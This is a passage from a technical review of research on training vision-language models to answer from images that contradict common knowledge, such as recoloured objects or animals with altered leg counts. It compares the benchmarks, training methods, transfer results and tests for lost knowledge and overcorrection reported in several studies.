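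Yang and colleagues also tested a prompt that told the untrained Qwen model to identify possible misleading features before answering. The prompt raised its accuracy on all 124 photographs from 37.9% to 51.6%, and slightly raised its accuracy on ordinary questions. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from making the model check for misleading features.

The unseen cues were also usually similar to cues in the training data, because the split left out individual cues rather than whole categories. Yang and colleagues group the 124 cues into six categories, and two of these make up 70% of the benchmark. In one, an object suggests something that often accompanies it, such as ski poles suggesting skiing. In the other, the most prominent thing in the picture draws attention away from what the question is about. The test is therefore more like testing a model on new objects with the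 same kind of alteration than on a new kind of alteration. Leaving out a whole category would be a stricter test.

SpuriVerse is still good evidence that a model can learn something broader than a list of exceptions. It is weaker evidence about memorized facts, because not all the errors it covers come from prior knowledge. A model that expects rain when it sees umbrellas is using a prior, but a model distracted by a figure jumping in the middle of the picture hasn't recalled anything.

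### Counting legs and counting other things

Alam trained models to count the legs of drawn animals. The models improved much more on the altered animals in VLMBias than on its logos, flags and game boards. All of these tests involve counting, so transfer was limited even within one kind of alteration.

Half of the 8,192 training drawings showed birds with one, two or three legs, and the other half showed normally four-legged animals with three, four or five. Because the leg counts could be below, at or above normal, the model could not do well by always adding one to the number it remembered. A badly designed training set therefore does not by itself explain the limited transfer.

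Another of Alam's experiments suggests a different reason. Alam turned the VLMBias pictures upside down and asked the models, without training them, to report legs as "ITEMs". This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on altered animals from 0% to 20.5%, almost the same as the 21.8% and 22.2% it reached after the two kinds of training. The same changes had little effect on the other subjects. Accuracy fell by 2 points on flags and rose by 2 points on game boards and 4 points on logos.

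Making the pictures and questions less familiar should weaken recall for all of these subjects. Since it mostly helped with legs, something else may limit accuracy on the others, such as the difficulty of counting 19 lines on a Go board. In that case, poor transfer from legs to flags does not prove that the model learned only about legs. The smaller 3-billion-parameter model, by contrast, reached only 1.5% with the unfamiliar pictures and questions but 34.6% after supervised training, so it may have learned more about how to count.

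A better test would first check that a model can count the relevant parts when it has no memorized number for them, such as the stripes on an invented logo. Failures on altered real logos would then be easier to interpret.

### Training on one rule or both

Alam's board-game experiment has a cleaner design, but it varies the rule in the question rather than the image. The standard and inverse rules always give opposite answers about who won the same finished game.

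A model that ignores the stated rule and always applies the standard one will score 80% under the standard rule and 20% under the inverse rule if it reads the board correctly 80% of the time. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 63.1% under the standard rule and 41.8% under the inverse rule. These scores add up to close to 100%, as one would expect from a model that makes little use of the stated rule.

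Alam built three training sets of 8,192 examples each:

| Training set | Games | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | All four | Standard |
| Inverse only | All four | Inverse |
| Both rules | Tic-tac-toe and Reversi | Standard and inverse |

Training on one rule lowered accuracy on the other, even though the model had been trained on all four games. Training on both rules also helped with Connect Four and Dots and Boxes.

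Training on both rules is like training on balanced image pairs, because a model can no longer do well by ignoring the rule. For conflict images, the equivalent would be training on ordinary and altered versions of the same animals. The analogy is imperfect because the rule is stated clearly in words, while a model may not notice an alteration such as a third leg.

The experiment also shows that the type of variety matters. Doubling the number of games did not teach the models to follow the stated rule, but including a second rule did. Similarly, showing a model a few birds with varying numbers of legs might do more to make it look at legs than showing it three-legged versions of a hundred different birds.

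### Captions with harmless changes

An earlier study of captions shows how behavior learned from one kind of change can spread to another. In 2024, a common way to improve CLIP was to train it to reject captions with small errors, such as "blue grass" for a photograph of brown grass. In *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*, Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues (2024) added a third caption that was changed but still true, such as "chestnut grass", and called such changes "hard positives".

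An earlier method, DAC-LLM, had raised accuracy on captions with a replaced word from 61.6% to 87.6%, when the test was only whether the original caption scored higher than the false one. When a true rewording also had to score higher than the false caption, DAC-LLM's accuracy was only 48.9%, compared with 46.8% for the original CLIP. On average, DAC-LLM scored true rewordings slightly lower than false ones. People ranked the captions correctly at least 97% of the time.

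Kamath and colleagues attribute this to training in which every changed caption was false. A model could therefore succeed by learning to detect changes instead of checking captions against the picture. Gurram later saw a similar problem with edited medical images, where a model reported lesions as absent when they were still there.

To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained CLIP on 591,753 captions, each with one false and one harmless change. Some changes replaced a word, and others swapped two phrases. They also trained separate models on one kind of change at a time, giving a small table of results by the kind of change used in training and in testing. Accuracy is how often a model scores both true captions above the false one, and guessing would give 33.3%.

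| Changes in training, both false and harmless | Test: replaced words | Test: swapped phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 46.8% | 49.6% |
| Replaced words | 59.0% | 55.6% |
| Swapped phrases | 51.6% | 61.9% |
| Both | 58.0% | 61.1% |

By the transfer measure, training on swaps gave 39% of the possible gain on word replacements, and training on replacements gave 49% of the possible gain on swaps. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues' CLIP model kept about two-fifths of its gain on kinds of edit left out of training. Part of the transfer may come from further training on accurate captions, since a model trained with only harmless changes also gained 3.0 points on replacements and 1.6 on swaps.

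Kamath and colleagues conclude that oversensitivity spreads to new kinds of change but that tolerance of harmless changes does not. Their measure of oversensitivity is how often a model ranks the false caption between the two true ones, and it supports this conclusion only in one direction:

| Training | Oversensitivity to replaced words | Oversensitivity to swapped phrases |
|---|---|---|
| None (original CLIP) | 23.2% | 21.7% |
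| False replacements only, average of five models | – | 23.2% |
| False swaps only, average of two models | 20.7% | – |
| False and harmless replacements | 17.8% | 26.5% |
| False and harmless swaps | 18.6% | 21.2% |

Training on replacements made models more oversensitive to swaps, even when the training included harmless replacements, but training on swaps made them less oversensitive to replacements. This suggests that, for conflict images, harmless edits should cover the same kinds of change as the edits that alter the answer. For example, harmless colour changes may not stop a model from overreacting to changes in the number of legs.

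### Variety or quantity

The linear analysis of edited data predicts that varied edits will transfer better than narrow ones. Testing this requires adding kinds of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, because a larger training set could help for other reasons.

When Joshi and He trained on text with more types of edit, accuracy on a different dataset rose. But they started with insertions, which had transferred poorly, and later added broad edits, which had transferred well. Some of the gain may therefore come from the particular types they added rather than from variety. Repeating the experiment with the types in a different order would help to settle this.

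Joshi and He also increased the number of edited examples without controlling their variety. On the sentence-pair task, edited data beat the same amount of ordinary data only when there were fewer than about 2,000 examples. On the questions about passages, more edited data worsened results on another dataset. They suspect that the edits repeated the same few patterns. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* also links the benefit of added examples to more varied wording.

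SpuriVerse provides evidence that the number of training pictures matters too. Training on ten generated pictures per cue instead of one photograph per cue, with the same number of cues, raised Qwen's accuracy on photographs with unseen cues from 45.6% to 78.4%. The smaller training set had only about 87 photographs, which may have been too few for the model to learn from. The generated pictures may also have been better training examples because they show the misleading cue more clearly.

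Yang and colleagues attribute part of their success to variety, because accuracy on unseen cues rose as they included more cues in training. But each added cue came with ten misleading pictures, which replaced ordinary questions. The results therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from the variety of cues and how much from the larger number of misleading pictures.

The balance may also depend on how much a model already knows. In Joshi and He's experiments, BERT, an older language model, was about as accurate on new data with edited examples (60.2%) as with ordinary ones (59.7%). RoBERTa, which had more pre-training, did worse with edited examples (70.0%) than with ordinary ones (73.8%). Current vision-language models have had far more pre-training than either, so they may need fewer examples of each kind, or gain less from narrow edits.

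Variety seems to matter more than quantity once a model has enough examples of each kind of alteration, but the evidence for this comes mostly from text. The results also count against the simplest form of the prediction that narrow edits transfer poorly, because training on single-word replacements, a narrow edit, transferred very well to replaced phrases. Transfer seems to depend on whether the new question relies on something the training taught the model to check.

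A useful experiment would train one model on 2,000 conflict images with a single kind of alteration, a second on 500 images of each of four kinds, and a third on 2,000 images of each of the four. It would then test all three on a fifth kind, along with ordinary images and questions about unaltered details. Rotating which kind is left out would show whether the benefit comes from variety or from one especially useful kind of alteration.

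## Tests for lost knowledge and overcorrection

Training on blue strawberries and three-legged birds can damage a model in three ways. The model may forget useful facts, report oddities in ordinary pictures, or follow the image even when the question asks about the usual fact. Each fault needs its own test:

| Fault | Test | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | No picture: "What colour are strawberries?" | "Blue", or "I can't tell" |
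| False oddities | An ordinary strawberry: "What colour is this strawberry?" | "Blue" |
| Following the image too far | A blue strawberry: "What colour is a strawberry usually?" | "Blue" |

A model with any of these faults could still get a perfect score on conflict images, where "blue" is the correct answer.

### What three methods cost the same model

Ma and colleagues compared the benefits and drawbacks of three methods on Qwen3-VL-8B. Post-hoc penalizes answers the model would likely give without an image, NaPO trains the model to reject answers from memory, and MAPS trains it on sentences about rare exceptions. The last four rows give accuracy on general benchmarks, which cover university-level questions (MMMU-Pro), visual logic puzzles (VisuLogic), a mix of visual skills (MMStar) and everyday photographs (RealWorldQA).

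| Measure | Before | Post-hoc | NaPO | MAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior adherence rate (lower is better) | 42.7% | 32.1% | 37.1% | 35.1% |
| Correct without the image, out of 4,500 | 147 | 385 | 209 | 154 |
| MMMU-Pro | 55.9% | 41.9% | 49.5% | 56.8% |
| VisuLogic | 28.1% | 21.5% | 24.9% | 27.9% |
| MMStar | 70.9% | 56.2% | 66.5% | 69.3% |
| RealWorldQA | 71.5% | 53.1% | 66.0% | 71.7% |

Post-hoc has both the lowest prior adherence rate (PAR) and the largest average visual information gain (VIG), 19.8 compared with 18.8 for MAPS. This contradicts the paper's statement that MAPS "achieves the strongest PAR and VIG improvements". MAPS has the best balance, since it reduced adherence by 7.6 points and lost at most 1.6 points on any general benchmark. In the six other models that Ma and colleagues trained with MAPS, the largest loss was 0.7 points.

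MAPS lowers benchmark scores more when it covers more beliefs. Lowering the selection threshold from 90% to 50% brought its adherence rate close to Post-hoc's, but its scores fell to 50.9% on MMMU-Pro and 63.8% on MMStar. Those losses are still much smaller than Post-hoc's. Ma and colleagues report only one setting each for Post-hoc and NaPO, so a milder version of either might also have reduced scores less.

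When a model answers ViSiP-Bench questions without the image, a higher number of correct answers is a bad sign. The correct answer is always an exception, such as a black swan, so a model that knows the usual facts should get nearly every question wrong. After Post-hoc, the number of correct answers rose from 147 to 385, so the model had stopped giving the usual answer to at least 238 more questions.

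Ma and colleagues conclude that the model's answers collapsed towards random guessing. Guessing on all 4,500 four-option questions would give about 1,125 correct answers, so 385 would be expected if the model guessed on about a quarter of them. But the model may instead have learned to prefer unusual answers. If it had been guessing without the image, it should often have switched from one wrong answer to another when shown the image. Such switches made up 6.0% of conflicts both before and after training, which fits a preference for unusual answers somewhat better. Counting how often the model still chose the usual answer without an image would help settle this.

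The general benchmarks cannot show whether the model has forgotten facts, because they test reasoning about images as well as knowledge. All four include images, and MMMU-Pro leaves out questions that a model can answer from text alone. Plain text questions about everyday facts would test forgetting more directly.

### Ordinary pictures after one-sided training

TACT, the method that trains on written scenes, seems especially likely to make a model report oddities that an image doesn't show, because all its training examples contradict common knowledge. Ling and colleagues also wrote captions that agree with common knowledge and questions about the usual facts while preparing the data, but they did not use either as training examples in their own right.

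Even so, accuracy on ordinary pictures hardly changed, going from 94.2% to 94.0% in CDH-Bench and from 91.6% to 91.9% in VLind-Bench. If the CDH-Bench score covers both question formats for all 300 ordinary pictures, the 0.2-point drop amounts to one more wrong answer.

This is strong evidence against a general habit of giving the odd answer. On the altered pictures in CDH-Bench, training removed about a third of the model's prior answers. If the model had replaced a third of its usual answers with odd ones whatever the picture showed, its accuracy on the ordinary pictures would have fallen from 94% to about 64%. The model must therefore have used something in the pictures to decide when to give the odd answer. Tests on ordinary pictures cannot establish whether it used the relevant detail or just a sign that the scene was strange.

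Multiple-choice questions may also miss some oddities that a model would wrongly report, since it can only choose one that the question offers. *CAVE* (2025) instead asks models to describe what is anomalous in a picture. The models' errors include objects that are not there, miscounts and wrong spatial relations. Five more elaborate prompting methods helped only a little. These models had no special training on conflict images, so a study of such training would need to compare models' descriptions before and after it.

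Ling and colleagues also found changes of no more than 0.2 points on three general benchmarks. The training may have done less damage because it updated only a small LoRA addition to the decoder and because many of the target responses came from the model itself. Updating all the weights gave lower accuracy on conflict images than LoRA did, but they did not report how it affected accuracy on ordinary images.

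### Damage that general benchmarks miss

Stable scores on general benchmarks are weaker evidence than they seem. In *When Repair Accuracy Misleads*, Qi and Wang (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B on yes-or-no questions it had answered wrongly. The questions were about objects, colours, positions, counts and negation in mostly ordinary photographs. The trained model corrected 82.8% of similar errors on new images. Its accuracy also rose from 87.4% to 92.4% on a separate set of 747 human-labelled question pairs, which included questions the model had answered well before training.

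But accuracy on one kind of question fell from 88.0% to 65.9%. These were negated questions about absent objects, such as "Is there no toaster in this kitchen?" for a kitchen without one. They made up only 6.1% of the negated questions in training, and the model seems to have learned to answer negated wording as if the object were present. A second version, trained on labels that had not been checked for errors, got 4.0% of these questions right. Its scores on the standard benchmarks that Qi and Wang had used during development were within 0.7 points of the first version's, so the problem did not show up on those benchmarks.

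Some of the damage depended on the question format. For 103 photographs of one object under another, the trained model answered both yes-or-no questions about a photograph correctly 26.4% of the time, down from 84.5%. When it chose among four captions instead, it picked the right one for every photograph. It could still recognize the scenes, but training had changed how it answered these yes-or-no questions about them.

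The model's accuracy at choosing which of two images matches a caption also fell, from 74.3% to 49.6%. Its typical response had shrunk from 131 tokens to 2. Asking it to describe both images before answering recovered 10.7 points on average, so part of the loss came from skipping that step.

Replay, which mixes general examples into the training data, limited other losses in accuracy. Most of the replay examples used the original model's own responses as targets. Without them, accuracy fell by 13.8 points on NaturalBench, a test of paired questions about natural photographs, and by 8.4 points on HallusionBench. But training on the replay examples alone reduced accuracy on the two-image task to 48.4%.

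Answer format can also distort the scores. On the general benchmark MMBench, the trained model appeared to gain 6.5 points, but this became a loss of 0.3 points when Qi and Wang used a scorer that could interpret more of the original model's responses. Answers in an unexpected format could also explain some of the losses from Post-hoc and NaPO, though Post-hoc's scores drop so much that format probably isn't the only cause.

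Models trained on conflict images should be tested on the skills closest to the trained one. For example, a model trained to say that the strawberry in an image is blue may lose the ability to say, when shown that image, that strawberries are usually red.

### Questions about the usual fact

Many models are already bad at this before any special training. The five models that Lietzow and colleagues tested on recoloured objects were at least 86% accurate when asked for the visible colour, but they did much worse when asked for the usual one:

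| Model | Usual colour, ordinary picture | Usual colour, recoloured picture |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 95.1% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.7% | 55.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 94.7% | 21.7% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 91.7% | 32.4% |
| PaliGemma-10B | 93.0% | 44.6% |

The models had clearly memorized the facts, because they answered correctly when the picture matched those facts. The larger Qwen and PaliGemma models did better than the smaller ones, but even the best model failed on nearly half of the recoloured pictures.

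Lietzow and colleagues studied how a model, when it succeeds, separates the question about this strawberry from the question about strawberries in general. They copied the model's internal state at one layer from its run on one question into its run on the other. Copying from the question about this strawberry could change the answer to the general question 3 to 19 layers earlier than copying in the opposite direction. This suggests that the visible colour is available first and that the model needs further processing to replace it with the remembered one.

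The few attention heads that promote this switch work differently across model families. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, these heads shift some of their attention from the image to the text when the question is about the usual colour. In the PaliGemma models, they attend to almost the same places but take different information from them.

Training that makes a decoder favour the image could weaken these heads. The model would then often fail to give the usual colour, as in the silencing experiment, but it could still score as well as before on a benchmark with questions only about what is in the picture. Lietzow and colleagues did not train any models, so it is unknown whether training on conflict images causes this damage.

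A limited search found no study that trained models on conflict images and tested them, both before and after training, on what the image shows and on what is usually true. Such a test would take little extra work. After training, Ling and colleagues could repeat the questions about usual facts that they used to choose their data, first without an image and then with a conflict image. The fairest score would be the share of images for which the model correctly answers both the question about the image and the question about the usual fact. A model that always reports what the image shows would score zero, even though it would answer every question about the image correctly.

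Training could also include both questions, much as Alam trained models on both board-game rules. If a model were shown a blue strawberry and asked both "What colour is this strawberry?" and "What colour are strawberries usually?", it would get one answer wrong if it always trusted the image or always trusted memory.

Research on text models supports making this distinction. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director for a film. A model should repeat the document's answer if the question begins "Based on this document", but not if it begins "Based on your own knowledge". *Task Matters* (2025) found that making text models rely more on a document, for instance by repeating it, can help on some tasks but hurt when the model should mainly use what it knows.

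An alternative is to adjust the model separately for each question. Ortu and colleagues strengthened the attention heads that favour memory while models completed sentences such as "The color of the strawberry is" about images of recoloured objects, which made the remembered colour more likely. The opposite adjustment had almost no effect because the models were already following the image. This method leaves the weights unchanged, but it still requires a way to decide whether each question should be answered from the image or from memory.

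### When memory should win

Memorized facts can also be more reliable than the image when the question is about the picture itself. Suppose one peacock in a thousand has three legs, so the prior odds are 999 to 1 in favour of two. If a sharp picture favours three by 10,000 to 1, the combined odds are about 10 to 1 for three. If a blurred picture favours three by only 10 to 1, the combined odds are still about 100 to 1 for two. A well-trained model should therefore answer "three" for the sharp picture and "two" for the blurred one.

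Zhou and colleagues compared models' answers at seven levels of blur with their answers to the sharp image. Many answers stayed the same at all seven levels, even when the outlines of objects were no longer distinguishable. When an answer didn't change, the model could have filled in a missing detail from memory, or it could have never used that detail. Repeating this test on ordinary pictures after training would show whether a model had lost the ability to make sensible guesses. Zhou and colleagues do not report such a comparison.

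Whether a guess is useful also depends on the task. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, knowledge of language helps models read many modern documents but can be a liability when a page is badly damaged. A plausible word may be enough for a rough summary, but in a transcription it may be a word the writer never used.

Some training methods teach models to decline in these cases. *Seeing is Believing? Mitigating OCR Hallucinations in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) used supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to make models recognize unreadable text and refuse to guess, which reduced invented text in unclear parts of documents. *DeFacto* rewards the answer "unknown" when the relevant part of a picture is hidden. Neither approach teaches a model when its memory is good enough to answer from. The *Evidence-RL* model showed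 the risk when it was given a blank picture and refused to estimate a cement truck's weight.

One training study tests whether a model can rely on memory over a misleading image, though its images are pictures of text. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,620 examples. In 70% of them, the image showed a passage with a false answer swapped in, and the target was the original, true answer. The other 30% paired images with claims that contradicted them. The researchers then tested the model on a different dataset and counted it as following an image only if it gave the image's answer all three times.

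| What the image shows | Followed before training | Followed after training |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer, when the model's memory is correct | 92.9% | 83.3% |
| A true answer, when the model's memory is wrong | 80.4% | 83.9% |

After training, the model followed false images less often and true ones slightly more often, so it had become more selective. If it had become less likely to follow images in general, both rates would have fallen. The trained model still followed more than four in five false images. Before training, it had followed false images more often than true ones, so it started with little ability to tell which source was right.

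Preference training gave a less balanced result. Lee, Yoon and Kim used DPO to make the model prefer the true answer over the one in the misleading image, then tested it on an image and a text passage that gave two different false answers. It followed the image in 38.2% of cases, down from 41.1%. But when the image came first, its existing preference for the text became much stronger, so it had partly shifted from one misleading source to the other.

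These examples teach the opposite of conflict-image training, where the image is always right. A model trained on both would need to tell a photograph of a real blue strawberry from a page with a false claim. A limited search found no training study that tests this with photographs. Researchers could photograph red strawberries under blue light, add photographs of strawberries that really are blue, and ask the model what colour each strawberry would be in daylight. To answer correctly, the model would have to use its memory for the first group and the image for the second.
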